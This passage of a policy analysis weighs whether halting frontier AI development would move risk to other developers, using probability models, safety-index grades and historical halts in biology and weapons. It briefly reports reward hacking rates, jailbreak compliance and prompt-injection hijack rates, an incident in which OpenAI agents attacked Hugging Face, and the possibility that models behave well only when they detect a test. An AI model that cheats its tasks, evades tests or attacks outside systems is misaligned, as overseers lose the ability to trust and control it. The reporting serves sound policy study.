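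The formula also leaves out the value of the extra time itself. A person who thinks m is 0.9 will value an extra year because everyone is alive during it, even if researchers learn nothing. The formula also counts only the first developer. If five developers reached the threshold one after another, each with an independent 10% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 41%. A careful first developer lowers that figure only if its AI helps protect the world from the others.

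### Whether the danger depends on the builder

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it does not matter who builds superintelligence first. If any company or group builds it with "anything remotely like current techniques", they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their reason is that developers grow these systems through training rather than designing them, and cannot choose the goals that training produces. They add that if a system powerful enough to defeat everyone goes wrong, its developer gets no second attempt. In their view, good intentions and careful management solve neither problem, so m is close to 1 for Anthropic, xAI and a Chinese national project.

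They therefore have little interest in who would use superintelligence well. *Aligned to whom?*, on the book's website, describes choosing the values to put into an AI as "a problem that, frankly, we would love to have". At an m of 0.99, the difference in u in the example above would mean a loss of only 0.002. But a halt that only moved the explosion elsewhere would also achieve almost nothing unless the delay lowered m, which is one reason they ask for an international ban rather than for one country to stop.

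The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, uses slightly weaker words. It wrote in May that if anyone anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe" (MIRI, 2026). An m of 0.6 would fit that description, but the halt in the first table would then do harm, raising the loss from 0.64 to about 0.69. Someone who thinks disaster is only probable therefore can't dismiss the question of who comes next as easily as someone who thinks it is nearly certain.

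In his November essay, Amodei writes that the risks of AI "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build ..." and by the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea of one probability that applies to everyone. He says that whether a developer loses control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can inspect what is happening inside the model, and whether it is willing or required to hold the model back when something looks wrong. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices.

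Amodei adds a reason why a halt by a careful company might also raise the risk at other companies. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company pushes the rest to match it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. The leading company has the most influence of this kind, and would eventually lose much of it by halting. Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

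Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he judges Anthropic's own standard "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, a company that leads both races draws its rivals towards superintelligence faster than it makes them safe.

The two sides' arguments are more alike than they seem. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about current techniques, so they allow that a developer with much better techniques might survive. Amodei counts holding a model back among the choices that lower the risk. They disagree about whether any developer has, or will soon have, methods that work on systems far more capable than people. If nobody has them, waiting lowers m most, and it makes little difference which developer goes ahead.

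A review in Lawfare argues that the book doesn't prove its thesis, because the risk of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

Who builds it first affects the chance that the AI is misaligned more than the chance that a misaligned AI then wins. We can treat m as the product of these two chances. A careful developer can lower the first, but can lower the second only a little through good monitoring and security, because it depends largely on how well the rest of the world can defend its networks, laboratories and armed forces. If the chance of misalignment is 50% at a careful developer and 80% at a careless one, and a misaligned AI would win 30% of the time, then m is 15% for the careful developer and 24% for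 the careless one. The developers differ by 30 percentage points in the chance of misalignment, but by only nine in m. Time spent improving the world's defences would lower m for both.

Another view is that m depends less on who the builder is than on how far ahead it is, since a close rival leaves little time for precautions. Suppose that m is 0.2 for a developer with a year's lead and 0.4 for one without, and that u is 0.1 for both. If the first developer halts and the second takes its place, the loss rises from 0.28 to 0.46, even though the second developer's character is no worse.

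This view favours a surgical pause over a permanent halt by one company, because the remaining companies would be competing closely after a permanent halt. It may also count against a permanent American halt. Several Chinese laboratories have models of similar capability, so none would have much time to spare unless Beijing merged their projects or made them all slow down.

### How safety practice differs

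The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five companies answered. The table gives the overall grades and the grades for two of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, research and internal controls for AI that matches or exceeds human ability.

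| Developer | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The three Chinese companies did worse than the three leaders. None of them had published a safety framework, the document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Neither had Mistral, the French developer. Reviewers based Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades largely on Chinese regulation, and described leaving safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The regulations still matter, though. If Chinese developers do what their government tells them, how good their safety practice is after an American halt would depend mostly on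 the government, which could change it quickly.

But xAI, an American company, ranked below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba, and the reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Unlike xAI, Z.ai answered the institute's survey. The index does not grade Moonshot, ByteDance or Xiaomi, which are among the Chinese developers most likely to carry on.

Judging by the grades, premise 5 seems weak when a single leading company stops. If Anthropic halted, OpenAI and Google would be most likely to replace it, and they scored only slightly lower than Anthropic. The premise would be stronger if Meta or xAI reached an intelligence explosion first. It is also stronger for a national halt, where the successor would probably be Chinese, though weaker than American politicians tend to assume.

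The leading developers may also be becoming more alike as the more cautious ones weaken their commitments. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's index suggests that the voluntary safety system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. In a comment published with the index's grades, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, accused companies of planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

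Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Its policy paper *2028* (May 2026) reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, under a common technique for bypassing safeguards, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and wants tighter export controls on them, so it had reason to choose unflattering figures. The DeepSeek model also dates from 2025. Still, the figures on publication agree with the institute's findings.

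Tests of the models themselves give more mixed results. In December the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker whose measures include reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 did it 4.1% of the time. Open-weight models from Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but so was one from the American chip company Nvidia. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed American models, did it 50.9% and 62.8% of the time.

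Google also had the best results on a different test, which measured how often attackers could hijack a model with malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing. Attackers succeeded least often against Google's larger Gemini 4 models, at 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. A developer can evidently be good at one kind of safety and poor at another, or more careful with one model than with the next.

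### From safety practice to loss of control

Much of this evidence concerns u rather than m. A model that helps anyone who asks for a weapon is dangerous because it obeys, and the DeepSeek test measured that kind of obedience. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, also measured it, by trying to get four leading models to assist with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Two models' safeguards held, and the other two models' safeguards failed. These results are good evidence that harmful use would be more likely with some developers than with others, but they are little evidence of which developer could control a superintelligence.

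Open-weight release widens this difference in u. When a developer publishes its weights, others can remove its safeguards, as noted in Anthropic's paper. But a Chinese developer close to causing an intelligence explosion might keep its model private, so its past releases are a poor guide to what it would do then.

Reward hacking is closer to m, because the system is pursuing something other than what its developers wanted. The measured differences are also very large, which supports Amodei's claim that builders' choices affect how models behave. But these tests cover present models, in scenarios where human testers can recognise cheating. A system much more capable than its testers might cheat in ways they miss, or behave well only when it detects signs of a test, so a low rate of reward hacking today doesn't rule out a high m later.

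The index has a similar limit. It has no way to verify what companies report about themselves, and poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The institute also campaigned for a pause in 2023, and David Krueger, another member of the panel, still does. That could make all the grades harsher, though it wouldn't obviously favour one company over another.

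Even perfectly accurate grades would not settle how m varies, because nobody knows how m depends on effort. If each improvement in a company's practices removes some of the risk, the difference between a D+ and an F matters a great deal. If controlling a superintelligence requires something that no company yet has, m is about the same for everyone. The reviewers' comments lean towards the second possibility. They called the companies' plans for extreme risks "entirely inadequate", and objected that methods for reading a model's internal workings or its written reasoning might reveal a problem without preventing it.

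The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, support the same conclusion. Both companies are among the three highest-ranked in the index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, before any of the incidents became public. If the companies with the best grades can't reliably contain their current agents, a good grade is weak evidence that they could contain far more capable ones.

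The incidents do not show that OpenAI and Anthropic are more dangerous than their rivals. Both companies run huge numbers of agents, including some of the most capable, so they have more opportunities for accidents, and they publish reports when accidents happen. A laboratory that never looks for such behaviour will have none to report. Both companies also repaired their systems in response to the incidents, which may partly explain GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate of reward hacking. The evidence shows that a careful developer's m is not close to zero today, but it does not show whether a careless developer's m is much higher.

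### Authoritarian control

People who focus on China in premise 5 are usually thinking about u, and some say so openly. *Beating China to ASI* (2025), a blog post on who would benefit if the US built ASI first, sets aside the possibility that AI kills everyone no matter which country builds it.

Anthropic's paper explains why it might matter a great deal which government is in charge. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and people can refuse, desert or rebel. Powerful AI might do that work instead. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, and the paper argues that better AI would make this cheaper and far more pervasive. The paper also predicts military effects. If a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would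 have been the first to have a system that finds and combines software flaws by itself.

In its most worrying form, the argument is that a regime could become permanent. A ruler whose soldiers and police were obedient machines would have no reason to fear a mutiny or a popular revolt. If superintelligence also gave that ruler a decisive advantage over every other country, nobody outside could end the regime either. Someone who expects this might set the successor's u at 0.8 rather than 0.3. The halt in the first example would then do harm even at an m of 0.9, raising the loss from 0.91 to 0.97. Relocation can still add at most 1 − m to the loss, which is 0.1 here, so it adds little for someone who already expects a disaster. The argument matters most to people who think the developer would probably keep control.

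The argument applies only if the whole US stops, or if the company that stops was all that kept the US ahead. It doesn't apply if another American company takes over.

Critics question how large the difference in u is. In a comment on the LessWrong essay *China won't win the AI race*, one reader accepts that the Chinese Communist Party might use a controllable superintelligence to keep itself in power forever, but doubts that an American superintelligence would put "democracy" in charge. The reader argues that it would serve whoever held power at the time, and that people who rise to the top in either country tend to want power. This is a good reason not to set the American u near zero. But courts, elections and a free press make it harder for an American leader to seize such a system unnoticed, provided they still work by then.

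Others argue that a government can treat its own people terribly without wanting to conquer anyone, and that an American race to stay ahead may look threatening enough to make such a government more aggressive. If they are right, the risk to other countries is lower, but the government's own people would still live under automated repression.

The essay argues that a party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong motive to prevent a rival power from arising inside its data centres, so distrusting the party's motives may be a reason to trust it more to stop a rogue AI. If so, China would have a higher u than the US but a lower m. As evidence, the essay says that Beijing has put other goals ahead of winning the race. Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to protect its own chipmakers, and has publicised court rulings that protect workers whom AI would replace.

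The motive is plausible, but neither example has much to do with fear of losing control. A government can favour domestic chips and full employment while ignoring that danger. The essay also acknowledges the main weakness of its case, that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news. It suggests that someone who noticed a fault at Chernobyl, or perhaps in a Chinese laboratory, would have reason to ignore it rather than report it. A Chinese employee who warned the public, rather than the party, would risk punishment.

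The argument from authoritarian control also assumes that being first gives a lasting advantage. Anthropic's paper describes the competition as a continuing contest, and says that calling it a race can wrongly suggest a finish line after which one side has won for good. In a continuing contest, China would gain influence if it were first, but others could still catch up. An intelligence explosion could change that, since a lead of a few months might become an enormous gap in capability before anyone else reached the threshold. But anyone who argues from this possibility that coming second is intolerable also has to accept that the first developer's own AI would rapidly outpace the people meant to control it.

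*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) turns that point into a general objection to racing. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. The paper argues that, on the same assumptions, a race raises the risk of war between great powers, because a state that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has reason to prevent it. It also argues that a race makes loss of control more likely and undermines liberal democracy in the country that runs it. If this is right, the alternative to a halt has a higher m and a higher u than the first row of a simple comparison would suggest. Anthropic's paper accepts part of this argument, warning that neck-and-neck competition would discourage careful testing and regulation. It proposes using tighter controls on chips and distillation to secure a lead of 12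 to 24 months, but this would make an American developer safer only if it used the time for safety work.

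## How earlier halts on research and weapons fared

Scientists and governments have stopped other kinds of work, and sometimes a rival carried on. As with AI, this rival's work counts as leakage only if the rival did more because of the halt.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that the bacteria might escape the laboratory carrying genes for cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone such experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*,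 the voluntary moratorium was "universally observed".

The moratorium was easy to obey because it was narrow and short. It covered only some kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, as Quartz points out, so most biologists could continue their work. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions that would let most of the research resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

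Nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim that the moratorium was "universally observed" can only apply to scientists whose work others could see. In April 1974, three months before Berg's letter, the Soviet government set up a secret biological weapons agency that later engineered microbes. Western biologists could not know whether its staff were observing the moratorium.

Some work did move abroad later, when the NIH guidelines were in force and several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his team to a British germ warfare establishment because it had a laboratory with the strictest level of containment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalled that they worked there for a month and failed. The start-up Genentech succeeded in August 1978 with synthesised genes, according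 to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. The American rules were much more lenient about synthesised genes than about genes taken from human tissue, so Genentech didn't need to move its work abroad.

The insulin race also led to a breach. In early 1977 a researcher in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. He destroyed the bacteria in March, after his head of department had spoken to an NIH official, and repeated the work with a certified carrier within months. The public learned of the breach that September from a report in *Science*.

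In the 1974 moratorium, as in the 2026 calls for pacing, researchers themselves raised the alarm before anyone had proved the danger. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment both alarmed biologists and encouraged entrepreneurs. But no company was yet earning money from the postponed experiments, whereas a halt on frontier AI would interrupt one of the world's most lucrative industries.

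### Embryonic stem cells

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed, but they could still create new lines with private or state money. Although this was a funding restriction rather than a halt, it has the best data of the cases here on where research goes when it is restricted.

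Early figures suggested that the US was falling behind in human embryonic stem (ES) cell research. In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) examined the 132 papers published by the end of 2004 that had used or created these cells, and found a significant gap between American and foreign publication rates. But they had no other field to compare it with, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to the policy.

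*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) compared citations of 16 founding papers on embryonic stem cells with those of 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields began with American breakthroughs in 1998, but the 2001 US limits on federal funding affected only stem cell research. American follow-on research fell 35–40% below the expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered. Researchers at elite universities and those with foreign collaborators accounted for most of the recovery.

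In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted papers instead of citations and found no significant overall effect from the limits on federal funding. Americans contributed to 34% of the 1,847 papers published by 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. State governments had replaced much of the missing money, providing $250 million in 2007 alone. Research became concentrated in the states that funded it, so much of the work that moved stayed in the country.

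Other studies disagree about the later years. *The race is on* reports that the American publication rate slowed and then fell between 2008 and 2010, while *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* reports no decline in the American share.

The policy did most damage to the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. In *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, Moon and Cho (2014) found that the American share of papers on creating new lines fell from 25% before the policy to 14% in 2002–05, then rose to 27% in 2006–08. The first figure is based on only two American papers and the second on only five. Four of those five had foreign co-authors, which suggests that Americans continued the work by collaborating with people in more permissive countries.

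Some other countries restricted the research itself, usually by law. Vakili and colleagues' figures show how their share changed, and a simple calculation shows how hard it is to tell whether research declined or moved elsewhere. The middle row assumes that countries with restrictive policies cut their output by two thirds and that other countries did not react.

| Share of papers | Restrictive countries | United States | Permissive countries |
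|---|---|---|---|
| Other stem-cell research, 1999–2010 | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| Embryonic stem cells, if nobody else reacted | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| Embryonic stem cells, actual | 11% | 34% | 54% |

Almost all of the increase in the permissive countries' share would have appeared even if the restricted work had disappeared rather than moved, so the increase alone is weak evidence of leakage. With RNA interference as the baseline instead, the permissive countries would have reached only about 44%, which leaves room for a real increase. People in China, India and Brazil also told a researcher whom Vakili and colleagues cite that American reluctance had given them an opening. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that the American limits had increased funding worldwide. Some leakage therefore seems likely, but the shares can't show how much.

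As in AI, the US led a promising field in which other countries were eager to compete. But the sums were tiny by comparison. Federal spending on this research was about $24 million in 2005, which a state or a few rich donors could make up, whereas very few organisations could replace the compute of a leading AI company.

### The first gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to try to protect them from HIV. He had edited embryos from seven couples, according to *Biotechnological challenges*. A third child was born later, and He and two associates went to prison for breaking Chinese regulations (*Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*).

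Many countries prohibited such experiments, but there was no worldwide moratorium when He conducted his. The organisers of an international summit that month said that clinical trials were still too risky, but that it was time to define a responsible path towards them. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that prominent scientists called in *Nature* for a moratorium only after the births.

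He Jiankui's experiment came to light because he wanted people to know about it. He released a video on YouTube, though a journalist had already found documents about the trial online. Some scientists had been in contact with him beforehand, and *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that it is unclear how far any of them supported him. A developer that broke an AI halt for commercial or military advantage would have much less reason to announce it.

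The case shows how little one determined person may need to break a widely shared norm, but it was not leakage, because He Jiankui was not taking over work that somebody else had given up. Many laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary skills, whereas a frontier AI project needs a large organisation and a huge supply of chips. The norm survived the breach, and no other such birth came to light in the following years, but a norm against causing an intelligence explosion might not survive its first breach.

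### Nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium began with a unilateral halt. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just completed a series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. The United States dismissed the offer as propaganda and went ahead with its tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

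The gesture may still have had some effect. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests, and in August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American testing if the Soviet Union did too. By early November all three countries had stopped, but they had hurried to finish as many tests as possible first, so some of the testing had only been moved earlier.

The moratorium then lasted almost three years without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, but it had been working towards one for years and was not responding to the moratorium. Meanwhile, American scientists carried out dozens of secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields. Officials did not count these as tests, and the public learned of them only in the 1980s. The moratorium had stopped large, visible tests while small-scale research continued,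 as it does under Anthropic's delay to pretraining.

On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing. It set off dozens of devices in about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States was unprepared. Only two weeks before the Soviet tests began, it had disbanded the air force unit that supported its atmospheric tests. It conducted an underground test within weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A country that halts AI development could be similarly unprepared if its research teams disperse and a rival's do not.

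In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They exempted underground tests partly because they could not agree on how to detect them. Their testing moved underground and weapons development continued. The partial ban still achieved a good deal because it reduced radioactive fallout, which does harm in proportion to its total amount. A ban that let AI research continue in some less visible form would not have the same advantage.

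Like a halt on frontier AI, the moratorium on nuclear testing involved a small number of capable participants in intense rivalry. But a large nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run, and nuclear tests, unlike AI models, were not sold to customers.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, before any treaty required it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It has never had a system of inspections.

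The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but in April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a secret agency that engineered microbes. Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation, employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and developed strains that resisted many antibiotics. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the weapons programme's senior scientists, defected and revealed that it was ten times larger than the West had suspected. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's second-in-command, confirmed this after he defected in 1992.

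Much of this activity was probably not leakage, because the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons for decades. Alibekov later said he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing as well. If his superiors believed the same, the American halt failed as a signal.

Biological weapons have no commercial market, and Nixon gave up little by renouncing them, since the US had nuclear weapons and did not expect to need biological ones. A halt on frontier AI would mean giving up far more. Biological weapons most resemble frontier AI in that the same people and equipment can serve civilian and forbidden purposes. Biopreparat's factories could make medicines or weapons, and a data centre can run existing models for customers or train a new one.

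### The record of nuclear inspections

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has much of what the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. It took effect in 1970 and bars every member except the five recognised nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, and members get help with nuclear energy in return. American promises to defend allies, made mostly outside the treaty, have also given many countries less reason to want a bomb.

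Inspections have a mixed record. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. The discovery gave the world a warning but did not stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, inspectors regularly visited declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme, and learned its extent only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers to look for undeclared work.

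India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are only nine. The treaty is probably part of the reason, along with alliances and the difficulty of building a bomb.

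Four more countries getting nuclear weapons in over half a century is a good result for a treaty meant to limit their spread, but a halt meant to prevent an intelligence explosion would fail completely if there were even one exception.

### Comparing the cases with AI

| Case | Cost of continuing | Visibility of a breach | Commercial reward | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Low | Low until publication | Small at first, then large | A small but growing number of laboratories |
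| Embryonic stem cells | Low to moderate | High once published | Distant | Laboratories in dozens of countries |
| Gene-edited babies | Low | Low until someone talks | Small | Many laboratories and clinics |
| Nuclear tests | High | Very high, except for small or underground tests | None | Three countries, then four |
| Biological weapons | Moderate | Very low | None | Many countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | Moderate, with inspections | None | Dozens of countries |
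| Frontier AI | Very high | Large data centres are visible, but their use is not | Very large | About a dozen developers at most |

Unlike any of these cases, frontier AI offers commercial and military rewards together, so the temptation to continue is probably stronger. But the high cost and the small number of capable developers make it harder for anyone to take over the work of a developer that halts.

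The two Soviet cases suggest that whether a halt holds depends heavily on how visible violations would be. The Soviet government kept to the test moratorium for nearly three years, when other countries would have noticed a large explosion, but violated the weapons convention from the start, because violations were much harder to notice. This is only one government, and it may have valued the two programmes differently. Still, trust in Moscow's intentions was low in both cases, so it can't explain why one halt lasted longer.

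The cases provide no leakage rate applicable to AI. Only the stem-cell studies have suitable data, which are compatible with anything from very little leakage to a fair amount. The cases are better evidence that people look for the nearest permitted substitute, often in the same country, such as state money, synthesised genes or underground tests.

People can find a precedent for either side of the debate over pausing AI, such as Asilomar for a pause or Biopreparat against one. RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and observed that people already use such analogies to justify particular ways of governing AI. The cases here are famous ones, not a random sample, so counting successes and failures among them would not reliably show how often halts succeed.

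Famous cases are also an incomplete record of past halts. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that countries have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. These are easy to overlook because nothing came of them, although some, such as nuclear-powered aircraft, may have ended because they were expensive and impractical rather than out of restraint. Successful cheating is also easy to overlook. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention might still have a much better reputation if Pasechnik and Alibekov had not defected.

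## How much of the world a halt would have to cover

The coverage a halt on frontier AI needs depends on how long it has to last and how much remaining risk people will accept. Coverage is the share of the total chance of an intelligence explosion that comes from developers bound by the halt.

### From a target to a percentage

Take the three invented developers A, B and C again, whose rates add up to 0.35 a year. Suppose a government wants the chance of an explosion within T years to stay below q. The developers outside the halt can then have a combined rate of at most

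r = −ln(1 − q) / T

and the halt has to cover at least 1 − r/0.35 of the total. For a 10% chance over ten years, r is about 0.0105, so the halt must cover 97%. For a 10% chance over two years, r is about 0.053 and the halt must cover 85%.

| Length of the halt | Coverage needed to keep the chance below 10% | Coverage needed to keep it below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 85% | 1% |
| 5 years | 94% | 60% |
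| 10 years | 97% | 80% |
| 30 years | 99% | 93% |

A alone accounts for 57% of the total, and A and B together account for 86%. Halting both would just meet the two-year target of at most a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion, but the chance over ten years would still be 39%. Staying within the 10% limit for longer would require C, the weakest of the three, to stop as well.

These figures assume no leakage, meaning that outsiders do no more work than they would have without the halt. If outsiders' extra work restores a tenth of the risk that the halt removes, the two-year requirement rises from 85% to 94%. If leakage exceeds about 3%, only a halt that binds everyone can meet the ten-year target.

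The coverage required also depends on how likely an explosion would be without a halt, and people who think it more likely need a wider halt. Someone who puts the total rate at 0.035 instead of 0.35 needs only 70% coverage to meet the ten-year target.

### Why countries and chips are poor weights

The number of countries in a treaty is a very poor measure of how much frontier AI development it covers. The United States and China alone account for most of that development, and a treaty with 190 members would cover almost none of it if those two stayed out.

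Counting chips is better but can still mislead. In Epoch's sales data, 72% of the world's compute went to the US, 10% to China and 18% elsewhere. By that measure, a halt in the US and China would cover 82%, too little even for the two-year target. But hardly any of the remaining 18% belongs to a developer that could reach the frontier, so the true coverage is probably well above 82%. If an intelligence explosion requires a project with 5% of the world's chips, ten owners with 1% each add nothing to the risk unless they pool their chips. Chip share can also understate the risk from a developer with few chips but unusually good methods.

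The weights also change over time. Suppose a halt binds everyone except one weak developer with a rate of 0.005, so coverage is 98.6%. If that rate stays constant, the chance of an explosion within ten years is about 5%. If it doubles every year because training gets cheaper and the developer buys more chips, the chance passes 10% after about four years, and an explosion is almost certain within ten. A long halt therefore has to keep adding members or limit what outsiders can do.

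### Five designs

To compare possible halts, suppose that the total of 0.35 is made up of 0.10 for the leading American company, 0.20 for other American companies, 0.035 for Chinese developers, 0.005 for developers in other democracies and 0.01 for everyone else. Suppose also that a broad treaty that controls the chip supply would leave only 0.002, from hidden projects and determined hold-outs. All these numbers are guesses.

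| Who halts | Main developers left | Coverage | Explosion within 2 years | Explosion within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Its American rivals | 29% | 39% | 92% |
| All US companies | Chinese laboratories | 86% | 9.5% | 39% |
| All democracies | Chinese laboratories | 87% | 8.6% | 36% |
| The US and China | A Gulf-backed institute, Mistral, Cohere | 96% | 3% | 14% |
| Wide treaty with control of chip supply | Hidden projects, hold-outs | 99% | Under 1% | 2% |

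The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, which depend most on the rate assumed for Chinese developers. If that rate is 0.10 instead of 0.035, the two-year chance after an American halt rises from 9.5% to 21%, but the row for a joint US-China halt doesn't change. Joint action is therefore a good choice for anyone unsure how capable China is.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think an American halt might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect a halt by the US and China, without enforcement elsewhere, to gain a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. Two years may be an underestimate, because the next closest developers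 depend on foreign chips that a joint halt could deny them.

That dependence also makes the other democracies more important than they look in the table. They have few frontier developers, but some of them control essential steps in making AI chips.

### Control through chip suppliers

ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three of its plants support the process behind most AI chips. High-bandwidth memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US.

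An advanced AI chip normally needs all three, so the governments concerned could make sales conditional on joining a halt. A country without its own chip industry, such as the United Arab Emirates, would have no good alternative. China has one in Huawei, but Huawei is short of memory. Supplier control therefore works best against developers outside a US-China halt. It is weaker against China, which would have a strong reason to speed up its own production if it faced a total embargo.

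Beijing would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state, but there is a precedent for working around this. Although Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the US and the inspecting agency.

Suppliers have much less leverage over chips they have already delivered. The world had the equivalent of about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at half their peak speed, 100,000 of them would need about three hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow for a training run, and about a week to match Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute. Tracking only new chips would not be enough, even though they will soon outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, whatever their share of the total.

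An embargo on new AI chips can't hold capabilities down for long unless research slows a great deal. Chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so the existing stock would gradually shrink, but better training methods can offset the loss. Suppose half the old chips fail within two years while training becomes three times as efficient each year. The surviving chips could then do 4.5 times as much useful training as the whole stock could at the start. Even if efficiency grew by only 50% a year, they could do slightly more than the original stock.

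### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the full text of a draft treaty that combines limits on training, chips and research. The US and China would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections and update the rules.

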